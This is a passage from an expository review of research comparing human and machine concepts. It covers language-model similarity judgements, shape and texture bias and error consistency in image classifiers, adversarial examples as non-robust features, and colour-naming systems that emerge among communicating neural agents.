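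Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of 77 open models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. Models trained on images matched people no better than the rest. After the researchers accounted for other differences between models, training on images predicted a slightly worse match. The sample included few multimodal models, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions about them.

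Studdiford and colleagues gave every model only the names of objects, whereas Gemini, which had stronger results in the study by Du and colleagues, saw the same photographs as the human participants. The two findings therefore need not conflict. Seeing a picture when answering clearly helps a model match people's judgements of that picture. The evidence is mixed on whether training on images also changes how a model relates the words "lizard" and "leaf".

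### Which ingredients make a language model's similarities more human-like

Studdiford and colleagues studied which design choices are associated with a human-like arrangement of concepts. Their models ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model answered 35,000 questions about 128 THINGS objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. The researchers built a 30-dimensional map from each model's answers and compared it with the human map using Procrustes analysis. The score was the share of variance in the human map that the model's map explained.

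Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of how well a model matched people. This is further training on examples of requests and good responses, which turns a system that continues text into one that answers questions. Wider internal layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted a better match. Larger models matched people better on average, with a correlation of 0.45 between parameter count and score, but size had no clear effect once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Results for 213 emotion words were broadly similar.

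Part of the effect of instruction tuning may be an artifact of the test. A model that continues the text instead of answering the question will choose erratically, whatever its representations are like. Consistent with this, the scores correlated at 0.68 with a benchmark of how well models follow instructions. The researchers acknowledge that all of this evidence is correlational, and nobody trained otherwise identical models with only one factor changed.

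The newest version of the study adds two comparisons. GPT-5.4, which is far more capable than any of the 77 models though no longer OpenAI's latest, matched people less well than some of the open models did, so greater capability does not guarantee a closer match. FastText, which cannot converse and only gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on its use in text, matched people notably well. This suggests that a good score on common objects is fairly easy to get, because ordinary statistics of word use already contain much of the human arrangement.

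### Rocks as a harder test

Images of rocks make a harder test because most people have few words for the differences between them. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs. They turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map and compared it with a map based on human ratings.

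GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched people closely on lightness (a correlation of 0.93), shininess (0.91) and grain size (0.86), but poorly on the range from red to green (0.32). The red-green correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed the model's map ten dimensions before fitting it to the human one, so the colour information was present but spread across other dimensions. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, scored almost zero on the same range.

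Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how a separate group of people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories. They used an established psychological theory in which people classify a new item by comparing it with examples they remember. The similarity of two items decreases with their distance on the map, much as in Shepard's law. In the simplest case, the probability of choosing a category is the new item's total similarity to the examples in that category, divided by its total similarity to the examples in all categories. If a new rock's similarities to the remembered examples of granite add up to 3, and its similarities to all other remembered examples add up to 1, the theory predicts that 75% of people will answer "granite".

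| Source of the map | Variation in people's answers that it explained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% |
| Human similarity ratings | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% |
| CLIP (EVA02-E/14-plus) | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o's map predicted people's responses better than the map made from people's own ratings. This was probably because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so chance and fatigue distorted the human map, while GPT-4o rated every pair by the same standard. The advantage nearly disappeared (92.8% against 92.1%) when the researchers added five more dimensions that people had rated and gave each dimension its own weight in the theory.

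The ranking also shows that a similarity score is an imperfect guide to how well a model predicts people's answers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a slightly higher average correlation with the human dimensions than GPT-4o, but predicted people's answers much less well. GPT-4o's success with rocks did not extend to materials. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, its odd-one-out choices agreed with people's only 47% of the time, where chance would give 33%.

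### Does the match only return human structure?

One objection to treating these results as a discovery about machines is that people wrote the text, took the photographs and chose the labels. A model that matches human similarity judgements may only be reproducing what people put into its training data. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) raise a general form of this worry in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, arguing that when separately trained systems share a structure, it might come from the methods used to build the representations, the way human brains process information, or the human environments that produced the data.

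The objection seems right, though limited. FastText's good score shows that word statistics contain much of the human arrangement, and Xu and colleagues themselves describe the models' answers as reflecting the collective concepts of the people who wrote the training text. These studies therefore can't show that a learner with different data would arrive at the same concepts.

For predicting behaviour, however, how far a match extends matters more than where it came from. If a model groups objects as people do, a user can anticipate its groupings even if the model copied all of them. Similarly, Sanders and colleagues treat GPT-4o's map as a useful proxy for predicting people, without claiming that the model works as a mind does.

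A weakness of this reply is that most of these studies asked models to judge similarity, and Xu and colleagues asked explicitly about human experience. A model could answer such questions well because it knows how people group things, but use other groupings when carrying out a task.

The origin of a match between human and model judgements also gives some indication of where it will fail. If models get their human-like structure from what people write, it should be strongest for subjects that people describe often and weakest for those they rarely put into words. The poor ratings for bodily movement fit that pattern, as does a more recent result. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), researchers there gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical tests of vision. The systems were excellent at recognizing objects but bad at comparing the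 lengths of lines or judging unfamiliar shapes. A person who can name everything in a photograph can almost always tell which of two lines is longer, so a user who had seen only the object tests would probably have expected these systems to do so too.

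## Errors compared: shape, texture and trial-by-trial mistakes in image recognition

Most of the studies discussed so far asked models to judge how similar things are. In object recognition, a model only has to name what a picture shows, and researchers can learn what it relies on from the pictures it gets wrong. Differences between what people and models rely on tend not to show up with ordinary photographs, so researchers combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, or distort photographs until both people and models start to make mistakes.

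### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the best-known images of this kind for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They wanted to know how convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image recognition, tell objects apart. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Many researchers believed that such networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, but other findings suggested that surface texture might be enough.

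The team used style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the texture of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 16 everyday categories, using only source pictures that all four networks in the test had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The team told them there was no right or wrong answer.

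When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50 was 22.1%, and for the other three networks it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50's top label for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant".

These percentages are shape-bias scores, calculated by dividing the number of shape decisions by the total number of shape and texture decisions. Suppose a model classifies 100 cue-conflict images and chooses the shape category for 30, the texture category for 50 and some other category for 20. Its shape bias is 30/80, or 37.5%. The score leaves out the other 20 decisions, so it doesn't show how often the model recognised either cue.

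The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training data. Small patches of a photograph are often enough to identify its ImageNet category. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the images. Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A network with the same patch limit, trained and tested on these stylized images, reached only 10%.

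A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. It also handled every distortion tested except blur better than an ordinary ResNet-50, although it had seen none of them in training. Its accuracy on normal photographs was only 60%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network, but a network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on normal ones did slightly better than the ordinary network. For a while, these results suggested that making networks rely more on shape, as people do, would also make them more reliable.

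### Problems with the shape-bias score

Later studies found faults in both the images and the score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in cue-conflict images. Agreement between people, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People in the 2018 study had correctly named nearly all of the original texture pictures, so the textures seem to become hard to recognize when style transfer blends them with a shape. If people often can't tell what a texture belongs to, their choice of the shape may not reflect a preference.

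Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, where agreement was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Part of that improvement comes from choosing categories that people recognise easily by shape, such as an hourglass, or by texture, such as a strawberry.

The original experiment may also have pushed people towards shape and networks towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives a network more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have made them focus on shape.

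Burgert and colleagues instead took ordinary photographs, weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its normal accuracy after they smoothed the texture, but only 28% after they cut each photograph into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces. On the shuffled photographs, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62%. The researchers concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. But by the study's own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The results therefore show that older networks depended heavily on intact parts, but are weaker evidence that texture mattered little to them.

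The shape bias formula also ignores how often a model recognises either shape or texture. Kim and colleagues note that a model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. Low recognition rates do occur in practice. When CNNs could answer with any ImageNet label instead of choosing among the 16 categories, their answers matched the shape category in only 4% of cue-conflict images on average, and the texture category in 21%. A model's shape bias can therefore rise just because it has become worse at recognising textures.

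Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed a test that a model can't pass in this way. They generated pairs of pictures in which both pictures use the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

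Training on stylized images raised shape bias a good deal but had little or no effect on the anagram score, and the same was true of two other methods known to raise shape bias. Across 86 models the two scores correlated at 0.64, so the cue-conflict test is at best a rough guide to which networks use the overall arrangement of parts. Ordinary accuracy is not a reliable guide either. Two models of similar design named 76% and 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly but solved 24% and 78% of the anagrams. The best models, which had learned without labels or by matching images to text, came close to human scores on the anagrams, so some networks evidently do use the overall arrangement.

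Researchers still use the test, though some now interpret it more cautiously. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a network partly to imitate another that had learned from an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so captures edges more reliably than textures. The imitating network's shape bias moved towards the human level. Citing Burgert and colleagues, Kihara's team describes this as a shift in preference and does not claim that the network strictly relies less on texture. The team also shuffled pieces of the images, and the network's accuracy fell more sharply than an ordinary network's. This is separate evidence that it depended more on shape.

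### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborn babies see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision sharpens over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this slow start helps people learn to recognise objects by shape. They combined decades of measurements of human vision into a schedule of how sight develops from birth to age 25. During the AI's training, software degraded the photographs to match what a person could see at each age, with each pass through them representing one to four months of life.

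With ordinary training, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. The schedule raised it to between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the settings. The version that reached 0.70 was also slightly more accurate than the ordinary network (65.0% against 63.0%), but a version that reached 0.83 lost about four percentage points of accuracy.

When Lu and colleagues simulated each aspect of development separately, limited contrast raised shape bias to 0.73, while blur, the focus of earlier work, raised it only to 0.41. Their contrast simulation deletes the weaker components of an image, and those that remain mostly carry the overall outline. The order of the images also mattered, since networks that received the same degraded images in a random order ended up with a lower shape bias.

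The other tests that Lu and colleagues ran are important because cue-conflict images have problems. One used simple shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. The most shape-biased of their networks identified 36% of the shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14% for one trained on stylized images. Two chatbots from 2024 and 2025, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified 15% and 21%. Although 36% is low, the result suggests that the schedule changed how the network processes shape, which stylized training had largely failed to do. The networks were also more robust to noise, bad weather and poor image quality, and at least twice as accurate as the ordinary network on the most severe distortions. Training on human similarity judgements can also improve robustness, but here the researchers changed only the network's visual input and used no human judgements of the pictures.

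### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can both be right 80% of the time and make entirely different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, which measures how much more often two observers err on the same trials than would be expected from their accuracies alone.

Suppose a person names 90% of a set of images correctly and a network names 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the images, and both will be wrong on 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. They will therefore agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 74% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, the error consistency is

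κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.23

The formula is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare two people's answers. A kappa of 0 means the two agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same images. The person and the network in this example could reach at most about 0.62, because the network makes twice as many errors.

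In the example, the person and the network are both wrong on 5% of images, compared with the 2% expected by chance. Shared errors help safety by making it easier for people to predict where a network will fail. But they also make human checks of the network's answers less useful, because the person checking is more likely to miss the images that the network gets wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to the responses from the 2018 experiments. On cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, while ResNet-50 and people had only 0.068. The networks were much more consistent with one another. CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the brain, had an error consistency of 0.711 with ResNet-50 but only 0.066 with people. At the time, it was the leading model of the primate visual system on a benchmark that compares networks with brains. So a network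 can resemble the brain on one measure and make mistakes that are largely unrelated to ours. The networks' agreement also suggests that one would have been a poor check on another's mistakes.

Small differences between these scores mean little. *Beyond accuracy* reports 0.080 for AlexNet, a 2012 network, but this doesn't show that AlexNet was more human-like than its successors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for such scores and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to distinguish between models.

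Larger models only partly closed the gap with human vision. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 kinds of altered image. On 12 kinds, the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy, but more robust models did not make more human-like errors. People were still more accurate on the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. On these five, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, made the errors most like people's.

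The amount of training data alone doesn't explain CLIP's result. Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had poor error consistency with them. Still, training data seemed to matter more than design. Two networks of the same design trained on very different images shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn whatever shortcuts their training images allow, so networks trained on the same images end up with the same weaknesses.

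### More accurate than people, with different errors

Two features of the 2021 comparison may have favoured the models. People saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and the training data of models that learn from the web may have included blurred or noisy photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) addressed both in *LAION-C*. They invented six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with geometric shapes, and gave nineteen people two and a half seconds to look at each image.

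The best model was far more accurate than the best person on three of the six distortions. They were about equal on the other three, although people beat every model on the hardest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. Yet error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use strategies people don't, probably including background cues.

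Models have thus passed human accuracy on these tests without coming to share human errors. This is partly a mathematical limit. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest possible error consistency with people at each level of accuracy on the 17 image sets from 2021. It peaks at 0.674 for a model that is right 67% of the time and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, because a model that makes very few errors can share very few with people. Beyond a certain point, requiring human-like errors therefore means accepting a less accurate system.

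Wolff and colleagues also found that blurring test images can make a model's errors more human-like. The previous record on this benchmark belonged to Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier. Those researchers suspected that learning to generate images had made it more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. To test whether this alone could explain the result, Wolff and colleagues took an open version of CLIP with no generative training and blurred the test images before it classified them. This is called low-pass filtering, and it keeps coarse patterns while removing fine ones.

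| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision model | 0.26 | 0.87 | 80% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| Open version of CLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| The same model with blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

Blurring made the model less accurate and more like people on every measure. The researchers also used a computer to search for the filter that would raise error consistency the most, and that filter also mainly removed fine detail. They think blurring works because it imitates the human eye and the first stages of visual processing, which lose fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. The best amount of blur roughly matched measurements of human vision at 200 milliseconds.

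Blurring the images raised the network's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96 without changing its learned features, so a good part of its apparent disagreement with people came from the images it received. This fits Rosch's point that categories depend on what the perceiver can perceive. The record score is a limited guide to practical use, because an AI system ordinarily receives sharp images and a person checking its work can look for longer than a fifth of a second.

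### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong and people get right, usually one made or selected for that purpose. Typically, someone changes the pixels of a photograph so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a network that had correctly labelled it "dog" now labels it "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the network is often responding to real patterns. For years, most researchers had regarded such failures as flaws, perhaps caused by chance patterns in the training data.

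"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as anything a network can compute from an image. Let *y* be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let *f*(*x*) be the value of the feature for image *x*. The feature is useful for predicting the label if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each image.

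A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps a network label images but that an attacker can make misleading with changes too small for people to see. For example, a faint pattern might correctly distinguish cats from dogs in 90% of photographs. Counting +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, its average score is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If an attacker can always make it indicate the wrong animal, the average falls to −1. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, so it does not favor ears and tails over such a pattern.

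To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues started with a standard set of small labelled photographs. For each one, they picked a new category at random, changed the pixels slightly until a network assigned the picture to that category, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled; an obvious picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

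The new network did well on untouched photographs. What people could see in its training pictures had almost no connection with the labels, so the network must have learned from the tiny changes. The same faint patterns must therefore help to distinguish cats from dogs in untouched photographs too.

A second experiment supported the same theory. The researchers constructed images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. A network given ordinary training on these images was accurate and fairly resistant to attacks. The theory also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same non-robust features.

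Removing a network's reliance on such features does not make its vision human-like in general. In their 2021 comparison, Geirhos and colleagues included five networks with different amounts of adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Networks with more of this training had a higher shape bias but also made more errors on randomly degraded images. Rotating the images by 90 degrees halved accuracy.

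Later work has qualified the theory. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are less alien than they sound. A network may respond to a small part of something people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and an attacker can alter that part without changing the animal's overall appearance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. If they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, which is harder than learning to predict one set of labels.

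Other adversarial examples may exploit no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2019, citing examples that another researcher had constructed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one particular trained network.

This distinction matters because some people cite adversarial examples as evidence of non-human concepts when they argue about the motives of AI systems. A faint pattern that reliably separates cats from dogs is a non-human concept in a fairly full sense, because it works for the task and matches no grouping that people use, whereas a blind spot is only a mistake. The relabelling experiment offers a way to tell them apart, because if a new network trained on the altered images does well on normal photographs, the alterations must contain something that is true of cats and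 dogs in general.

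## Simulated languages: how artificial agents divide up colour

Image classifiers learn from photographs that people have chosen and labelled. Researchers can also give artificial agents a problem that people face, such as telling someone else which colour they mean, and see what categories the agents develop without human labels.

Human languages divide up colour in different ways. English has eleven basic colour words, while Nafaanra, a language of Ghana, had three when linguists surveyed it. A language with one colour word would be easy to learn, but its speakers couldn't use colour to ask for the red cup. Having a separate word for every shade would make a language precise, but nobody could remember all the words. Many researchers think languages fall between these extremes because speakers need words that are both simple and informative, an idea that goes back to Rosch's work on categories.

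Colour is the usual test case because it is easy to measure and there is a great deal of data on how people name it. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020) points out that an experimenter can turn red into orange in small steps, which is hard to do with a car and a truck. For the World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies named the same 330 colour chips. Researchers usually place these chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people.

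### The information bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, put the balance between simplicity and informativeness into a formula. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. People can't distinguish very similar shades with certainty, so the model treats what the speaker has in mind as a set of probabilities centred on one colour and spread over its neighbours. Call this mental state *M*, the word *W* and the colour itself *U*. The best naming system is the one with the lowest value of

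*F* = *I*(*M*;*W*) − *β* · *I*(*W*;*U*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one thing gives about another. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The first term is the system's complexity, or how much information the word gives about the speaker's exact mental state. The second is its accuracy, or how much information the word gives the listener about the colour. The number *β* sets the weight given to accuracy. If *β* is 1 or less, the best system has a single word for everything, and as *β* grows without limit, every chip gets its own word. The best systems for all values of *β* form a curve that shows the greatest accuracy possible at each level of complexity.

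Suppose there are only four colours, red, orange, blue and turquoise, and each comes up equally often. A speaker who has seen red gives red a probability of 80% and orange 20%. For a speaker who has seen orange, these probabilities are swapped. Blue and turquoise form a similar pair.

| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | *F* when *β* = 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
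| Red with orange, blue with turquoise | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Red with blue, orange with turquoise | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Four separate words | 2 | 1.28 | −0.56 |

Both two-word systems have a complexity of one bit, because each word covers half the colours. But if one word means "red or orange", a listener who hears it can rule out blue and turquoise. If it means "red or blue", the listener assigns 40% each to red and blue and 10% each to orange and turquoise, which leaves much more doubt. Grouping similar colours therefore makes the words more informative without adding complexity. Four separate words are more accurate still, but at this value of *β* the gain doesn't outweigh the added complexity.

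Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the surveyed languages and American English with the best possible systems. The languages fell short of the limit by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 when the researchers measured complexity by the number of common colour words, as an earlier theory did. The languages also grouped colours much as the optimal systems did, with an average dissimilarity of 0.18, where 0 means identical. The researchers used the naming data to estimate how often people want to mention each colour, which the calculation requires. To avoid biasing the results in the theory's favour, they tested each group of languages with an estimate made from the other groups.

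*Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeated the analysis and again found human languages close to the limit, towards its simpler end. The formula doesn't explain why they are at that end, since systems with one word or 330 words are also efficient by its standard.

### Pairs of networks that develop their own colour words

If efficiency were enough to produce human colour categories, any system under pressure to be efficient should develop them. Kågebäck and colleagues tested this with two neural networks that started with no human colour names. One network, the speaker, received a colour chip and sent a word to the other, the listener, which used the word to guess the chip.

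Both networks then received a reward based on how close the guess was. A guess 10 CIELAB units from the target earned about 90% of the maximum, and one 50 units away earned about 8%. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, gradually produced a shared set of words. The resulting systems came close to the best trade-off between simplicity and informativeness, although nothing in the reward penalized complexity. Random noise in the chips and messages seems to have had an effect similar to such a penalty, because it reduced the number of words the networks used.

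*Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) gave the listener an easier task. It received a word and two colour chips, and had to choose the chip the speaker meant. The speaker had 1,024 words available, more than enough to give every chip its own. All 60 successful pairs of agents still developed systems that were near the limit of efficiency and about as simple as human ones.

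The networks' colour-naming systems stayed simple even though more words would have helped them win. In the hardest version of the game, the best pair of networks succeeded 95% of the time with a system whose complexity was 2.50 bits. A system built with a clustering algorithm succeeded every time, but its complexity was 5.39 bits.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this simplicity to the use of separate words. Letting speakers blend several words during training made the systems more complex, and the most blending also made them less efficient. Giving speakers larger networks didn't make their systems more complex, and with separate words it made them simpler. The researchers conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of communication with separate symbols and does not depend on human biology.

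That conclusion seems reasonable for efficiency, but the experiments provide less evidence about whether machines would arrive at human categories on their own. The networks received colours as CIELAB coordinates, so they started with an approximation of human colour vision. In Kågebäck's game, the reward also counted two colours as close if they look alike to people. An agent with sensors for other wavelengths would have different distances between colours, and the same pressure could lead it to group them differently.

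Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, built the pressure for efficiency into training. Their agents maximized a weighted sum:

*λ*<sub>U</sub> · utility − *λ*<sub>I</sub> · reconstruction error − *λ*<sub>C</sub> · complexity

Utility measures how well the agents do the task, which here is telling the target colour from another. Reconstruction error measures how inaccurately a listener would recreate what the speaker saw, whatever the task. A person who hears "blue" learns something about the colour whether they need to find a blue cup or avoid a blue box, and agents' words are useful across tasks in the same way when reconstruction error is low.

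As the researchers increased the penalty on complexity, neighbouring categories merged, including yellow and orange. This produced a range of colour-naming systems close to the theoretical limit. The researchers then looked for the system that best matched each of the 110 languages. Without varying the penalty, they could not produce systems similar to all of these languages.

The result shows that engineers can steer agents towards human-like colour words by controlling complexity. It doesn't explain how human languages became efficient, since the training objective already contained the balance it was meant to produce. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, a fuller version of the work, also took the frequency of each colour and the amount of noise from Zaslavsky's model of human colour naming.

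### Efficient systems unlike any surveyed language

The naming systems that Chaabouni's networks developed were efficient but did not always resemble human ones. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, asked how common such systems are. They made 800 artificial systems, all within the range of complexity found in the World Color Survey. For each one, they picked between three and ten colour chips at random as category centres and gave every other chip a high probability of sharing a word with the nearest centre.

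All the random systems were close to the efficiency limit, and they tended to be closer to it than the human systems were. Yet 38% of them did not closely resemble any surveyed language, and these were also more efficient than the human systems.

The 38% figure depends on the threshold for counting a system as unlike human ones. Carlsson and colleagues took three random systems that looked clearly different from human ones, measured how far each was from its closest human match, and used the smallest of these distances as the minimum. The human systems may also look less efficient than they are, because speakers of a language disagree and make mistakes, while the random systems follow an exact formula. Neither point overturns the main finding that many efficient systems are unlike human ones.

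There are so many because efficiency requires neighbouring colours to share a word but doesn't determine which neighbours. If red, yellow, green and blue were spaced evenly around a circle, pairing red with yellow and green with blue would be exactly as efficient as pairing yellow with green and blue with red. Real colour space is less regular, so some sets of boundaries are better than others, but many are nearly as good as the best.

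Another proposal is that human categories are the easiest to learn. Human colour categories are mostly convex, meaning that if two colours belong to a category, so do the colours between them. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reports that neural networks learn convex colour systems more easily than others, and that adults and baboons also learn convex rules more easily.

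Carlsson and colleagues found that convexity and ease of learning don't distinguish human colour systems from others either. Their random systems were at least as convex as human ones, and neural networks learned them just as well. The same was true of systems that divided the colour chart into vertical stripes by hue, with no distinction between light and dark. These striped systems were not especially efficient, so convexity and ease of learning don't guarantee high efficiency.

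### Learning, talking and passing words on

Carlsson and colleagues then looked for a process that would lead to efficient systems and, among those, to human-like ones. They used a method in which each generation consists of a new speaker and a new listener, both small networks. The first generation starts from random colour names, and every generation then goes through the same steps:

1. The speaker learns from colours and names produced by the previous generation's speaker. The listener then learns from the new speaker by playing the naming game.
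2. The two play the game together, with the reward based on how close the listener's guess is. Both networks now change, so the meanings of words can shift.
3. The speaker names 300 colours drawn from the 330 chips, some of them more than once. The next generation learns from these examples and has to fill in the rest.

The cycle continued for up to 250 generations, or until the system stopped changing much.

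Even when the networks had 100 words available, this process produced systems that were efficient, more like human ones than the random systems were, and all within the human range of complexity. When the researchers started the process from the 302 random systems that didn't resemble any surveyed language, the systems' average dissimilarity to the closest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, and they became slightly more efficient.

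When the researchers removed the joint game, so that each generation only learned and passed on examples, the systems tended to become too simple. About 6% ended up with one word for all colours. When the researchers kept the game but ran only one generation, the systems tended to be more complex, and some went well beyond the human range.

A plausible explanation is that fine or irregular distinctions are hard to learn from a limited sample, so they disappear over generations. The game works against this by rewarding distinctions that help the listener. Carlsson and colleagues accept this general account, but say it is still unclear which details of the process matter. Their agents also talked without surrounding context, which people rely on heavily.

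Languages with three colour words give the best evidence that history matters as well as efficiency. The three-word systems people use differ noticeably from the theoretical optimum. Simulated three-word systems fell into two groups, a larger one that resembled real languages and a smaller one that resembled the optimum. Human languages may therefore have settled on a good solution that was easier to reach than the optimal one.

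### When agents start with human words

Agents can also start with human colour categories and lose them. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on English colour words from games between people, in which a speaker names one of three colour chips so that a listener can pick it out. The networks then played the same kind of game with each other, and a reward for success gradually changed how they used the words.

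Practice raised the agents' success rate from 87% to 94%, but the meanings of their words changed. The average distance between the agents' typical example of a word and the human one rose from about 10 to 40 CIELAB units. The categories also became more scattered. Their convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24 on a scale where 1 means fully convex, compared with 0.32 for the human data. A person who heard one of these agents say "green" could easily picture the wrong colour, even though the agent's partner would usually choose correctly.

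Zhang and colleagues suspected that a single pair can settle on meanings that work only for the two of them, so they had each speaker play with up to 30 listeners in turn. In some runs they also repeated the rarer colour words during the initial training. Thirty listeners and moderate repetition raised convexity to 0.37, and they judged this combination the most human-like overall.

It barely reduced the drift from human meanings, though, which was still about 38 units. Adding listeners without the repetition increased the drift to 49 units. The drift after practice was smallest, at 27 units, with one listener and the most repetition. Talking to more partners made the categories tidier but did not by itself keep them close to the human ones. All the partners were other networks, and the reward never depended on whether a person would understand.

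### Language models and made-up colour words

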